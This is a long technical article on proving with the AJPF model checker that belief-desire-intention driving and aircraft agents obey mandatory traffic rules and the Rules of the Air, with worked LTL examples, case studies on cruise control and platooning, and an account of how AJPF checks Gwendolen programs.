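# Proving that a driving agent never ignores mandatory traffic rules

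## Mandatory traffic rules, driving agents and proof by model checking

A driving agent is the program that makes an automated vehicle's high-level decisions, such as stopping, waiting or entering a junction. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that such a program obeys traffic law. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) proposed proving that the agent never ignores a "must" directive, an instruction from a traffic rule with legal force. They suggested using AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a tool that checks every run of an agent program for violations of a stated property, and said this property about "must" directives was straightforward to prove.

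RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor) is a program that returns the directives that apply to a reported driving situation. The paper presenting it does not prove that a driving agent never ignores mandatory traffic rules, and states that no verification was carried out. It adds that a proof would show that the vehicle follows the rules of the road only if RoTRA represents those rules correctly, and it assumes throughout that the car reports its situation truthfully.

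### Which rules are mandatory

The Highway Code applies to road users in England, Scotland and Wales. According to its *Introduction*, the words MUST and MUST NOT identify legal requirements. A driver who disobeys one commits a criminal offence and risks a fine, penalty points, disqualification or, in the most serious cases, prison. Each of these rules cites the legislation behind it. Other wording, such as "should", "should not", "do" and "do not", is advisory. Drivers are not prosecuted merely for ignoring the advice, but a court may use the lapse as evidence of liability.

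Rule 171, on stop signs, contains both a must-directive and a should-directive. In The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, it begins "You MUST stop behind the line at a junction with a 'Stop' sign" and cites section 36 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) gives the penalty for failing to comply with a traffic sign under that section as £100 and three points. The rule's other sentence, "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off", has no MUST in it. Stopping is therefore a must-directive, while waiting for the gap is, on its wording, a should-directive, which the Code only recommends. Under Rule 195, a driver should give way to a pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing and MUST give way once the pedestrian has moved onto it.

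An agent that obeys only the must-directives can drive badly. Collenette and colleagues built one in a simulator and named it "morally bankrupt". It obeyed every traffic light, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slow car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They describe this driving as strictly legal, yet they also write that the turn violated the directives to drive with consideration and with care and attention, both of which RoTRA labels "must". These remarks are hard to reconcile, and they also show why compliance with some mandatory rules will be hard to prove, since "be considerate" is far harder to translate into logic than "stop behind the line".

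The Highway Code is written to a human "you", which raises the question of who is responsible when a program drives. Under the Code, the person inside a self-driving vehicle is not responsible for how it drives while it is driving itself in a valid situation. Sartor and colleagues argue that at the highest levels of automation, liability falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers, which gives these groups a reason to want evidence about the program itself.

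### Where the driving agent sits

Engineers who use driving agents divide the vehicle's software into sensing, decision and control. Sensing software turns camera images and other raw readings into statements such as "stop sign ahead". The decision layer, which contains the driving agent, chooses how to respond. Control software turns that choice into steering, acceleration and braking. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) give the control system the tight loops of sensing and reacting, and give an agent above it the high-level choices, such as how to manage long-term goals.

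At a stop sign, the camera software recognises the sign and passes the agent a percept, an item of information from the environment. The agent decides to stop at the line, but its program contains nothing about brake pressure. A feedback controller, whose program contains nothing about stop signs, then repeatedly measures the car's speed and position and adjusts the brakes until the car stops.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) has a fuller example, in which a vehicle joins a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling together behind a leader. The agent sends the leader a request and waits for confirmation. It then instructs the vehicle to change lane and waits for the vehicle to report success. The lane change itself, including its geometry, happens during this second wait. Once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, the agent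 switches the steering controller to automatic.

This division is a design choice, which Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. They would confine neural networks to narrow jobs such as classifying images and leave the executive decisions to an agent built on explicit logic, because people can inspect logic more easily. A car in which one neural network maps camera images straight to steering commands has no separate decision layer to inspect.

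### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

AJPF checks belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a scheme that goes back to Michael Bratman's model of human behaviour. In a program, a belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the light is red", and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire, or goal, is a state of affairs for the program to bring about. An intention is a goal that the program is pursuing, together with the steps that remain.

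Plans connect these parts. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, give this one for a vehicle at a junction:

```
enter-roadjunction : at-roadjunction <- check-sign, watchout-for-road-user
```

The text before the colon is the trigger, here the goal of entering the junction. The guard comes next and is a condition on the agent's beliefs. Here, the plan may start only if the agent believes it is at the junction. The body, after the arrow, lists the actions to carry out, which are checking the traffic sign and then watching for other road users. If the guard is false, the agent needs a different plan for the same goal. A change of belief can also be a trigger. For example, a newly perceived pedestrian can trigger a plan to wait.

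Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) describe the loop such a program runs in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. The program reads its percepts, adds a belief for each new one and deletes beliefs that the percepts no longer support. Each of these changes counts as an event. The program selects an event, finds the plans whose triggers match it, discards those with false guards and picks one of the rest. It then carries out the next action of one of its intentions and starts again. The guard only determines whether a plan may begin, and the ordinary scheme does not test it again while the body runs.

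### Checking every run of a traffic-light agent

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a formula of temporal logic, a logic for statements about change over time. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. Until then, people mostly wrote correctness proofs by hand. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall in *Turing Lecture* that such proofs worked for small programs but were too hard to construct for large ones.

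A toy agent illustrates the method. It has four states and handles one traffic light after another. The example leaves out amber. Under Rule 175, a driver may continue through amber only if they have already crossed the stop line or if stopping might cause a collision.

| State | What is true in it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | The agent has no belief about the light | Waiting, Ready |
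| Waiting | The agent believes the light is red | Waiting, Ready |
| Ready | The agent believes the light is green | Waiting, Crossing |
| Crossing | The agent believes the light is green and moves over the line | Approaching |

A run is an endless path through the table. One run goes Approaching, Waiting, Waiting, Ready, Crossing, Approaching and so on. There are infinitely many others, because the light may stay red for any number of steps.

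Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs. In the formulas below, *red* and *green* stand for the agent's belief about the light, *cross* means that the agent moves over the line, and the signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if ... then". The main operators are these:

- □*p*, "always *p*": *p* holds in every state of the run.
- ◇*p*, "eventually *p*": *p* holds in at least one state of the run.
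- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*": *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds in every state before it.

An agent satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do.

Under Rule 176, a driver MUST NOT move forward over the white line on red. For the toy agent this becomes □¬(*red* ∧ *cross*), which is true because the agent moves over the line only in the state Crossing, where it believes the light is green. Four look-ups are enough to verify this for infinitely many runs. A car that never moves also satisfies the formula, so anyone who wants a useful vehicle must also check whether it ever crosses.

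The formula for that is ◇*cross*, and it fails. The model checker returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the property, in which the agent goes from Approaching to Waiting and stays there for ever because the light is stuck on red. The natural repair is to assume that the light works. *Linear temporal logic*, a set of lecture slides, includes □(*red* → ◇*green*) among its traffic-light properties, meaning that whenever the light is red, it eventually becomes green. ◇*cross* fails even under that assumption, because in the run Approaching, Ready, Waiting, Ready, Waiting and so on, the light turns red every time just before the agent moves. This run wouldn't worry a driver in practice, but the checker reports it because the table permits it.

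"Until" is also easy to misread, because it requires its second condition to hold eventually. The formula ¬*cross* U *green* requires that the agent does not cross before it believes the light is green, and also that it eventually believes this. The formula therefore fails on the run with the stuck light. Alves and colleagues use the same operator for Rule 171, where the vehicle stays stopped until there is a safe gap.

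Now suppose the agent's plan for crossing contains a mistake. Its guard is "the light is green", and its body has two actions: check that the junction is clear, then drive over the line. The guard is true when the plan starts, but the light turns red during the first action and the agent carries on with the second. In the table, a step from Ready to a fifth state replaces the step from Ready to Waiting. In this fifth state, the agent believes the light is red and moves over the line anyway. The model checker finds the state and prints the path to it: Approaching, Ready, Crossing on red. The programmer can see from the path where the plan went wrong. Emerson and colleagues call counterexamples invaluable for debugging and say that some people use model checking only for this.

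A test may well miss this fault. A test runs the program once under chosen conditions, and the faulty agent passes if the light stays red or stays green throughout. It fails only when the light changes during one particular step, so the tester has to think of that case or hit on it by luck. Collenette and colleagues tested their simulated cars at a traffic light, in an overtaking manoeuvre and in a right turn, which gives good evidence about the runs that took place. A model checker covers the other runs too, because it works through the states and the steps between them, which are finite in number.

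There can still be a great many states. Each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty of them give 1,048,576. According to Emerson and colleagues, plain enumeration can comfortably handle about a million states. Researchers have since found compact ways to represent far larger sets of states, but this growth, which they call state explosion, remains the main obstacle to model checking.

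"Every run" covers only the runs of whatever the tool examines. Ordinary model checking examines a model that a person wrote, like the table above, and someone who assumed that the agent tests its guard continuously would have left the faulty step out of the table. Program model checking avoids this problem by running the program itself. *Safe-ROS* (2025) explains that Java Pathfinder does this for Java with a modified virtual machine that explores all of a program's possible behaviours, and that AJPF extends it to agents. Dennis and colleagues note that checking the program is typically much slower than checking a model.

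### Decisions, motion and violations

Researchers who want automated vehicles to obey traffic law differ over what to examine. Dennis and colleagues verify the agent's decisions, aiming to show that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, whatever information it receives. Others check the motion. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, takes driving decisions made by a large language model and applies reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could go. Sartor and colleagues measure violations in a simulation, where roadside monitors record any vehicle that appears to break a rule, such as by running a red light, and a later step determines whether it had a lawful excuse, as an ambulance might.

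## The case for verifying the driver's decisions

The case for checking the driver's decisions comes mainly from Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues at the University of Liverpool. They accept that nobody can prove what a car will do on a real road. The road is continuous and unpredictable, but a model checker works only on a finite set of states, so somebody has to simplify the road before running the checker. Dennis and colleagues worry that these simplifications end up deep in the model's code, where the people who rely on the result won't find them. For example, a theorem that the car always stops in time may depend on a forgotten assumption that the tarmac is dry.

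They therefore prove a more limited claim. They replace the usual safety property, □¬*bad* ("nothing bad ever happens"), with □B¬*bad*, where B stands for "the agent believes". They read this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula is stricter than that. It requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, so an agent with no belief either way would fail it. For vehicles, they mostly check a more practical version, in which the agent takes a risky action only if it believes the action is safe.

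The model checker gives the agent every combination of percepts it could receive, instead of using a model of the road. Their cruise-control agent, for example, must handle reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. They admit it is debatable whether this case is impossible or is what a broken sensor would send. Either way, a property that passes the check holds for any sequence of those inputs.

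Assumptions about the world are added afterwards, as explicit premises. Dennis and colleagues show this with a simulated rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the human, they also had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the human stays still. Without the assumption that the human stays still, the proof fails, because a human who moves may always be in a different square from the robot.

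The rest of the case is about certification, which Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* as verifying a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. Control engineers have established ways to analyse steering and braking. The agent is the new part because it makes decisions that a human used to make, and the question is whether it decides as a competent human would, given the same information. Fisher, Dennis and colleagues also want the evidence to concern the program that runs in the vehicle, not a separate model of it.

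### An unmanned aircraft and three Rules of the Air

In aviation, an aircraft's certificate doesn't cover its pilot, who is licensed separately. If a program replaces the pilot, neither the certificate nor the licence covers the program's decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues therefore proposed proving that the program follows the Rules of the Air, the UK's equivalent of a highway code for pilots.

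The Rules run to about 15,000 words, and many of them are vague or depend on ideas such as likelihood and the other pilot's intention. Webster and colleagues picked three clear ones:

- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They left out rules that mention particular heights and distances. They also wanted rules that could conflict, as the two about turning do when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on.

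They first wrote a simple controller in PROMELA, the input language of the model checker SPIN, and then an agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. The agent taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. For the head-on rule, AJPF checked this property:

□(B *objectIsApproaching* → B *direction(right)*)

The rule requires that whenever the agent believes something is approaching, it also believes it is heading right. Whether the aircraft is actually heading right depends on the flight controls, which the model omits. The agent satisfied all three rules. SPIN had taken milliseconds per rule on the simpler model, while AJPF took minutes or hours.

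Webster and colleagues planted a realistic mistake in the agent to see whether the check could catch it. The correct agent deals with an approaching aircraft before navigation. The faulty version lacked this priority, so near an aerodrome it began to turn right to avoid a collision and then turned left to follow its route. They found the fault when they used AJPF to check the head-on rule.

They then gave the agent more judgement. Suppose the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. A sensible pilot would also turn left, since turning right would make a collision more likely. The improved agent does the same, which breaks the rule as written. Webster and colleagues therefore changed the property so that the agent must turn right if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn right. They also checked similar properties for an intended left turn and for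 an unknown intention. The agent passed. They argue that there is no real conflict, because pilots have always had to read the Rules with what they call airmanship. That is reasonable, but the proof now shows only that the agent obeys the researchers' interpretation of the head-on rule.

This study also falls short of the ideal of checking the program that runs, because its agent was a research model based on conversations with engineers at the aerospace company BAE Systems. Webster and colleagues point out that if an existing aircraft's software is written in another language, a Gwendolen version of it may be inaccurate, which would make the proof useless as evidence. One solution is to run the Gwendolen program itself on the aircraft.

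### Cruise control: a proof in two parts

An obvious objection is that passengers care about collisions, not the agent's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues answered it in 2013 with an adaptive cruise control, which drives at the speed limit but keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They combined other researchers' proof about the physics with their own proof about the agent.

The physical half comes from Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*. In their basic model, two cars drive along a straight lane. The leader may accelerate or brake as it likes. The follower may always brake, and may stand still once it has stopped, but it may do anything else only while this condition holds:

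```
x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)  <  x_l + v_l²/(2B)
```

Here *x* and *v* are position and speed, with *f* for the follower and *l* for the leader. *A* is the strongest acceleration, *B* the strongest braking, *b* the weakest braking that a car can be relied on to deliver, and ε the longest reaction time. The right-hand side is where the leader would stop if it braked at *B*. The left-hand side is where the follower would stop if it accelerated at *A* for the whole of ε and then braked at *b*. If the left side is smaller, the follower stops short of the leader even in the worst case.

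For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), with *A* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second. The follower needs 90 metres to brake, the leader needs 56, and the reaction term adds 21, so the gap must exceed about 55 metres. Loos and colleagues proved that cars which keep to these constraints never collide. They extended the result to any number of cars on any number of lanes, with cars joining and leaving. They assume that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly.

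The follower in this proof has no goals and no reasons. It picks at random from whatever the constraints allow. Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a Gwendolen agent that wants to reach the speed limit. Two of its plans, slightly shortened, are:

```
+!at_speed_limit : {B can_accelerate} <- perf(accelerate), wait
-safe : {~B driver_brakes, ~B safe} <- perf(brake)
```

With the first plan, the agent pursues its goal by accelerating if it believes it can, which means that it believes the gap is safe and that the driver is neither accelerating nor braking. With the second, it brakes when it stops believing that the gap is safe, unless the driver is already braking. The agent has four possible inputs: the gap is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. AJPF explored their combinations and proved □(A *accelerate* → B *safe*), where A means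 that the agent performs the action. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Cars that keep to the constraints never collide (Loos and colleagues).
2. The agent accelerates only when it believes *safe* (AJPF).
3. The agent believes *safe* only when the distance condition is true (assumed).
4. The agent therefore keeps to the constraints, and the car does not hit the one in front.

Dividing the work this way is attractive because each tool is used for what it does well. Tools for analysing motion usually treat complicated decision-making as a free choice, so they can flag problems that arise only from choices the real agent would never make. AJPF, on the other hand, can't handle the continuous movement of the cars.

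But the published property isn't quite enough to complete the argument. When the gap is too small, Loos and colleagues require a moving follower to brake, and AJPF proved only that the agent doesn't accelerate. A faulty agent that held its speed as the gap closed would satisfy □(A *accelerate* → B *safe*) and still hit the car in front. The agent has a plan for braking, so the missing property may well be true, but the argument needs a proof of it. The agent must also react within the time ε, which AJPF can't check because it has no clock.

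Dennis and colleagues omit the term ε*v_f* from the distance condition in step 3, probably through a copying error. In the example above, the shortened condition would allow a gap of about 34 metres, which is 21 metres too short. The agent would still pass verification in AJPF, because it receives *safe* as a ready-made percept and does not use the formula itself. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume the calculation is correct.

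They also built a version that changes lanes. It follows the Highway Code by keeping to the left lane except to overtake, and they used AJPF to prove that it moves right or left only when it believes the move is safe. They wanted to show that adding goals and road rules to the agent doesn't interfere with the safety constraints. They did not report a proof that the agent keeps left when it should.

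The paper gives no state counts or run times for either cruise-control agent, but its figures for a satellite controller suggest the scale. AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds when no faults were possible, and 16,609 states in 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds when any of three thrusters could break. The satellite work is also some of the best evidence that the method is useful. The team had already tested that controller in simulation and on hardware, but model checking still led them to add plans for cases they had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again just after a repair.

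### A platoon and two model checkers

The lack of a clock became a practical problem in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016), because joining a platoon depends on both the order of the steps and how long they take. A vehicle joining the middle of a platoon needs another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the human driver changes lane. Automatic speed control then comes on, followed by automatic steering once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one in front. The gap later closes to about 5 metres.

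AJPF checked the order of the agent's actions. Among other properties, it proved that an agent which never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts the lane change, and that an agent which never believes it is close enough never switches on automatic steering. Kamali and colleagues also checked that if the agent asks to join, eventually receives the agreement and is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

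The verification took about 12 hours for one agent, with simple stand-ins for its vehicle and the messages it received. AJPF explores every combination of percepts and messages, so checking several agents together was infeasible. Kamali and colleagues used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata (state diagrams with clocks), to check the platoon as a whole. They gave each manoeuvre a duration based on engineers' estimates: 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change, and 5 to 15 seconds for adjusting the spacing or closing up.

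| | AJPF | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | The Gwendolen program of one agent | Timed automata for a leader and three other vehicles |
| What it left out | Time, and the other agents' programs | The agents' beliefs and reasoning |
| Example of a result | No lane change without the leader's agreement | Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds |
| Run time | About 12 hours | Under 3 seconds |

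Kamali and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the two proofs, which is necessary because each proof covers a different simplification of the platoon. For AJPF, they replaced statements such as "a message arrives within three seconds" with "a message arrives eventually". This adds possible runs and removes none, so the agent's correct behaviour in the vaguer setting carries over to the precise one. For UPPAAL, they reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs, which leaves the timing unchanged because they treat the agent's own computation as fast enough to ignore. If both checks succeed, the complete system has both sets of properties.

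The theorem depends on keeping time and belief separate, which rules out, for example, a requirement that the agent believe something within five seconds. The cruise-control agent's duty to brake within its reaction time would fit only if restated in terms of percepts and commands rather than belief.

The platoon study comes closest to the ideal of verifying the program that runs. Kamali and colleagues stress that the code they checked also controls both the simulated vehicle and the real one they were developing. This is true only of the half verified with AJPF. They built the UPPAAL automata by hand, then tested whether the automata matched the agent code by extracting formulas from them and verifying those formulas on the code.

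A more serious gap is that the verified agent has no procedures for communication delays, either to keep the platoon safe during a short delay or to dissolve it after a long one. A platoon on a motorway could hardly operate without them. When Kamali and colleagues added these procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could no longer verify any property. Although the real program should be checked, the researchers reduced it to a size AJPF could handle.

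### What "deliberately" excludes

In all three cases the researchers claim that the agent never *deliberately* does the wrong thing. They use the word in a narrow sense. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a follow-up to the aircraft study, Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs and intentions as metaphorical. An agent accelerates "deliberately" into danger if it performs *accelerate* while the statement *safe* is absent from its stored beliefs. The claim does not cover anything else that can go wrong, including a missed obstacle, brakes that fail, and a faulty definition of *safe*.

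These exclusions can be large. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues on the 2011 work, models an aircraft whose sensor detects 95% of approaching objects. It uses PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and finds that the aircraft avoids every approaching object as required in only 87% of runs. The figure is presumably below 95% because a run can contain several encounters, and a single miss makes the whole run a failure. An agent with this sensor could still pass the AJPF check, because it turns right whenever it believes something is approaching and forms no such belief about an object the sensor misses.

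Traffic rules generally make no allowance for what the driver has failed to notice. Rule 171, on stop signs, applies whether or not the driver has seen the sign. Proving that the agent stops whenever it believes there is a stop sign therefore doesn't prove that it always obeys the rule.

The method can partly cover carelessness. A person who causes a crash by not looking can't adequately excuse it by saying they saw nothing. The aircraft agent in the follow-up study has to request information from its subsystems, so it could also fail to look. One of the 23 properties that Webster and colleagues checked in that study is that the agent always eventually polls the air traffic control link again. This rules out an agent that stops polling permanently, but not one that polls too rarely, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

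Safety and legality can also conflict. In the follow-up study, Webster and colleagues write that the safest course may sometimes be to "deliberately break" a rule, and their left-turning aircraft does this. In such cases, no agent can avoid both every choice it believes to be unsafe and every choice it believes to be illegal, so someone has to decide which takes priority and write the property accordingly.

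There is a decent argument that a regulator could accept a guarantee that leaves so much out. Regulators license human pilots who have shown that they know and apply the rules, without requiring them to be infallible, and certify the instruments separately. A proof about the agent's decisions would replace part of the pilot's examination, and it is better in one respect, because an examination samples only a few situations. Under the UK guidance that Webster and colleagues cite in the follow-up study, unmanned aircraft should behave equivalently to manned ones, and a proof about decisions is directly relevant to that requirement.

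Under the same guidance, unmanned aircraft should also be no less safe than manned ones, and safety depends on what happens in the air. Aviation regulators often want safety measured in numbers. According to the longer report, a single failure that could be catastrophic must not occur more than once in a billion flying hours. A proof that the agent never deliberately chooses to collide doesn't provide a failure rate. Webster and colleagues accept that conforming to the Rules of the Air is not sufficient for certification, and they offer their proofs as one piece of evidence. A regulator could reasonably accept the exclusion on those terms, provided that somebody else is responsible for the sensors, the controls and the definition of *safe*. These are aviation standards, though, and a road regulator might set different ones.

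Dennis and colleagues would like to include probabilities in the proof itself. For example, a theorem might state that if sensor readings and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent will never come to believe that it is in a bad state. Such a theorem would cover only what the agent believes, so the regulator would still have to find out how often the agent is in a bad state without believing it.

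## How AJPF checks an agent program

AJPF checks an agent program by running it. Whenever the program could go more than one way, AJPF tries one way and comes back later for the others. This takes three layers of software. The top layer is the agent program, usually written in Gwendolen. The middle layer is an interpreter, a Java program that carries out the agent's plans, which developers build with a toolkit called the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). The bottom layer is Java PathFinder (JPF), which runs the interpreter and returns to the untried options. The whole package is called the MCAPL (Model-checking Agent Programming Languages) framework. Dennis (2018) describes it in *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder* as a suite of tools for building interpreters and verifying the programs they run.

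### A Gwendolen program and its reasoning cycle

Dennis and Farwer introduced Gwendolen in 2008 to test the AIL, and wrote in their paper *Gwendolen* that they did not intend it as an actual programming language. Researchers later used it to program the aircraft, cruise-control and platoon agents.

A Gwendolen program lists the agent's initial beliefs, its initial goals and its plans. This toy agent for traffic lights has only plans:

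```
:name: car
:Plans:
+red : {True} <- brake;
-red : {True} <- go;
```

The trigger `+red` fires when the agent comes to believe that the light is red, and `-red` fires when it stops believing this. Both guards are `True`, so the plans always apply. Larger agents also have goals of two types. An achievement goal lasts until the agent believes that the goal is true, whereas a perform goal ends once the agent has carried out its steps.

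Gwendolen's version of the BDI loop has six stages:

1. Select an intention, and clear away any that are finished.
2. Find the plans that match the intention and whose guards are true.
3. Choose one of them, by default the first.
4. Carry out the next step of the intention, such as an action, a change of belief or a new goal.
5. Perceive the environment.
6. Collect messages from other agents.

The agent carries out only one step per cycle, which can produce states the programmer did not expect. Dennis and Farwer give the example of an agent whose plan for picking up a block first adds the belief that it has picked up the block and then removes the belief that its hands are empty. Between these steps the agent holds both beliefs, so the property that it never holds both is false. Swapping the two steps would remove the problem.

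If no plan applies to a goal, the interpreter creates a "problem goal" event, to which another plan can respond. For a change of belief with no applicable plan, it supplies an empty plan and the agent carries on. A driving agent with a badly written guard could therefore learn that the light is red and do nothing, without any error message.

In Gwendolen, perception creates intentions to change the agent's beliefs, so that a programmer can write plans that account for how reliable the information is. The AIL also has simpler rules that update the beliefs immediately.

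### The interpreter and the machine that runs it

The AIL is a set of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, with ready-made rules for changing them. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, includes one of the simplest rules, which applies when the next step of an intention is "add belief *b*". The rule removes that step and adds *b* to the agent's beliefs. An interpreter for a particular language is mostly a selection of such rules, sorted into the stages of a cycle.

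This design saves work because JPF has to be adapted to beliefs and goals only once. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues report in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011) that an interpreter for GOAL, another BDI language, took about two weeks to write, and one for a simpler language about a week. They did not prove that their interpreters follow the language definitions exactly, so an error in an interpreter could undermine a result. They also designed the AIL to make model checking fast, although this makes programs run somewhat slower in ordinary use. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that checking does not slow the agent down in operation, because it takes place before the agent goes into service.

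Java programs normally run on a virtual machine, a program that executes compiled Java instructions one at a time. JPF is a replacement virtual machine. NASA's *Java Pathfinder (JPF) core system* page describes its ordinary use as finding defects such as deadlocks, where parts of a program wait for each other forever. JPF is itself written in Java, so it runs on an ordinary virtual machine, and the agent's interpreter runs on JPF.

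When the program reaches a choice, such as which of two agents moves next or the answer to a random yes-or-no question, JPF stores the program's complete state. It takes one option and runs the program until it ends or reaches a state that JPF has already visited. JPF then restores the state stored at the most recent choice with an untried option and takes that option. The search ends when no untried options remain.

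A driving agent's program never ends, so JPF must recognise states it has already visited for its search to finish. A cycle counter in the interpreter would prevent this by making every state look new, but programmers can mark such variables for JPF to ignore when it compares states.

### The property specification language

AJPF requires properties to be written in the property specification language (PSL). The 2011 version by Dennis and colleagues has five basic formulas, each about a single moment. Users combine them into longer formulas with ¬, ∨ ("or") and two operators for runs over time, U and R. In the table, *ag* names an agent and *f* is a simple statement such as *red*.

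| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B(*ag*, *f*) | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G(*ag*, *f*) | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I(*ag*, *f*) | *f* is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(*ag*, *f*) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and *ag* performed it |
| P(*f*) | *f* is a percept that holds in the environment |

The agent's programming language defines what "follows from" means. In the AIL, a statement follows if the agent has stored it or can derive it with simple if-then rules. ¬B(*car*, *red*) is therefore true of any agent that has neither stored nor derived *red*, including one that hasn't looked at the light.

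P can express facts that the agent has missed. If another aircraft is on a collision course and the radar fails to report it, P(*collision*) is true and B(*ua*, *collision*) is false, where *ua* is the unmanned aircraft.

The statement *f* must be ground, meaning that it contains no variables, so PSL cannot express "for every pedestrian *x*, if the agent believes *x* is on the crossing, it gives way". Somebody has to write a separate formula for each named pedestrian, and the result covers only those pedestrians. PSL also does not allow one belief inside another, or "always" inside a belief.

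The action operator needs the most care because formulas that look alike can mean different things in different papers. In 2008, Dennis and Farwer defined A as true if the agent had performed the action at any time so far. The 2011 definition covers only the last action that changed the environment, and some later papers write D instead of A. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) also has an operator ID, for intending to take an action.

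U is the "until" of ordinary LTL, and R is "release". The formula *p* R *q* means that *q* holds up to and including the first moment when *p* holds, or forever if *p* never does. "Always *q*" can be written as *false* R *q*, and "eventually *q*" as *true* U *q*. (The definition of R in the 2011 paper has *p* and *q* swapped. This must be a slip, because *false* R *q* could then never be true.) PSL has no operator for "in the next state", partly because it's often unclear what should count as the next step of an agent program.

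### One agent by hand

The toy agent is small enough to check on paper. Suppose that its interpreter updates beliefs at once when it perceives, and that the light may be red or not red at every perception. At the end of each cycle, the agent is in one of six states:

| State | Believes red? | Event to handle | Last action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | No | None | None | 1, 2 |
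| 2 | Yes | `+red` | None | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Yes | None | *brake* | 3, 4 |
| 4 | No | `-red` | *brake* | 5, 6 |
| 5 | No | None | *go* | 5, 6 |
| 6 | Yes | `+red` | *go* | 3, 4 |

In state 2, for instance, the agent has just seen a red light. During the next cycle it brakes and then perceives again. If the light is still red, the agent is in state 3; otherwise it is in state 4. JPF would build the table by following the twelve possible steps and turning back each time it reached a state it had already visited.

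Take the property that whenever the agent believes the light is red, it eventually brakes:

□(B(*car*, *red*) → ◇A(*car*, *brake*))

AJPF looks for a run that breaks it. It starts from the negation, which describes such a run: at some point the agent believes the light is red, and from then on *brake* is never its last action. AJPF turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a state diagram that reads endless runs. Some of its states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. For this property, two states are enough:

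- **Idle** is the starting state. The automaton can always stay here. It can also move to Unanswered when the agent believes the light is red and its last action is not *brake*.
- **Unanswered** is the accepting state. The automaton can stay here only while the last action is not *brake*. If the agent brakes, the automaton has nowhere to go and abandons this attempt.

AJPF then pairs the states of the program with those of the automaton. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF builds these pairs as the program runs, which is more efficient than building them all first. A violation is a reachable loop of pairs that includes an accepting state, since the program could repeat such a loop forever.

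For the toy agent, the automaton state Idle can pair with all six program states. Unanswered can pair only with states 2 and 6, where the agent has seen red and has not yet braked. Both lead only to states 3 and 4, where the last action is *brake*, so the automaton cannot stay in Unanswered. No loop among the eight pairs passes through an accepting state, so the property holds for every run.

If the braking plan has the guard `{B moving}` but the programmer forgot to write anything that adds the belief *moving*, no plan applies in state 2 and the interpreter discards the event. The agent then enters a new state 7, in which it believes the light is red, has no event to handle and has never acted. It stays there for as long as the light is red. The pair of state 7 and Unanswered leads back to itself, which is the loop AJPF searches for. JPF has stored the path to this pair, so the counterexample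 is 1, 2, 7, with state 7 repeating forever.

A more obvious property for a driving agent is that it never goes on red:

□(A(*car*, *go*) → ¬B(*car*, *red*))

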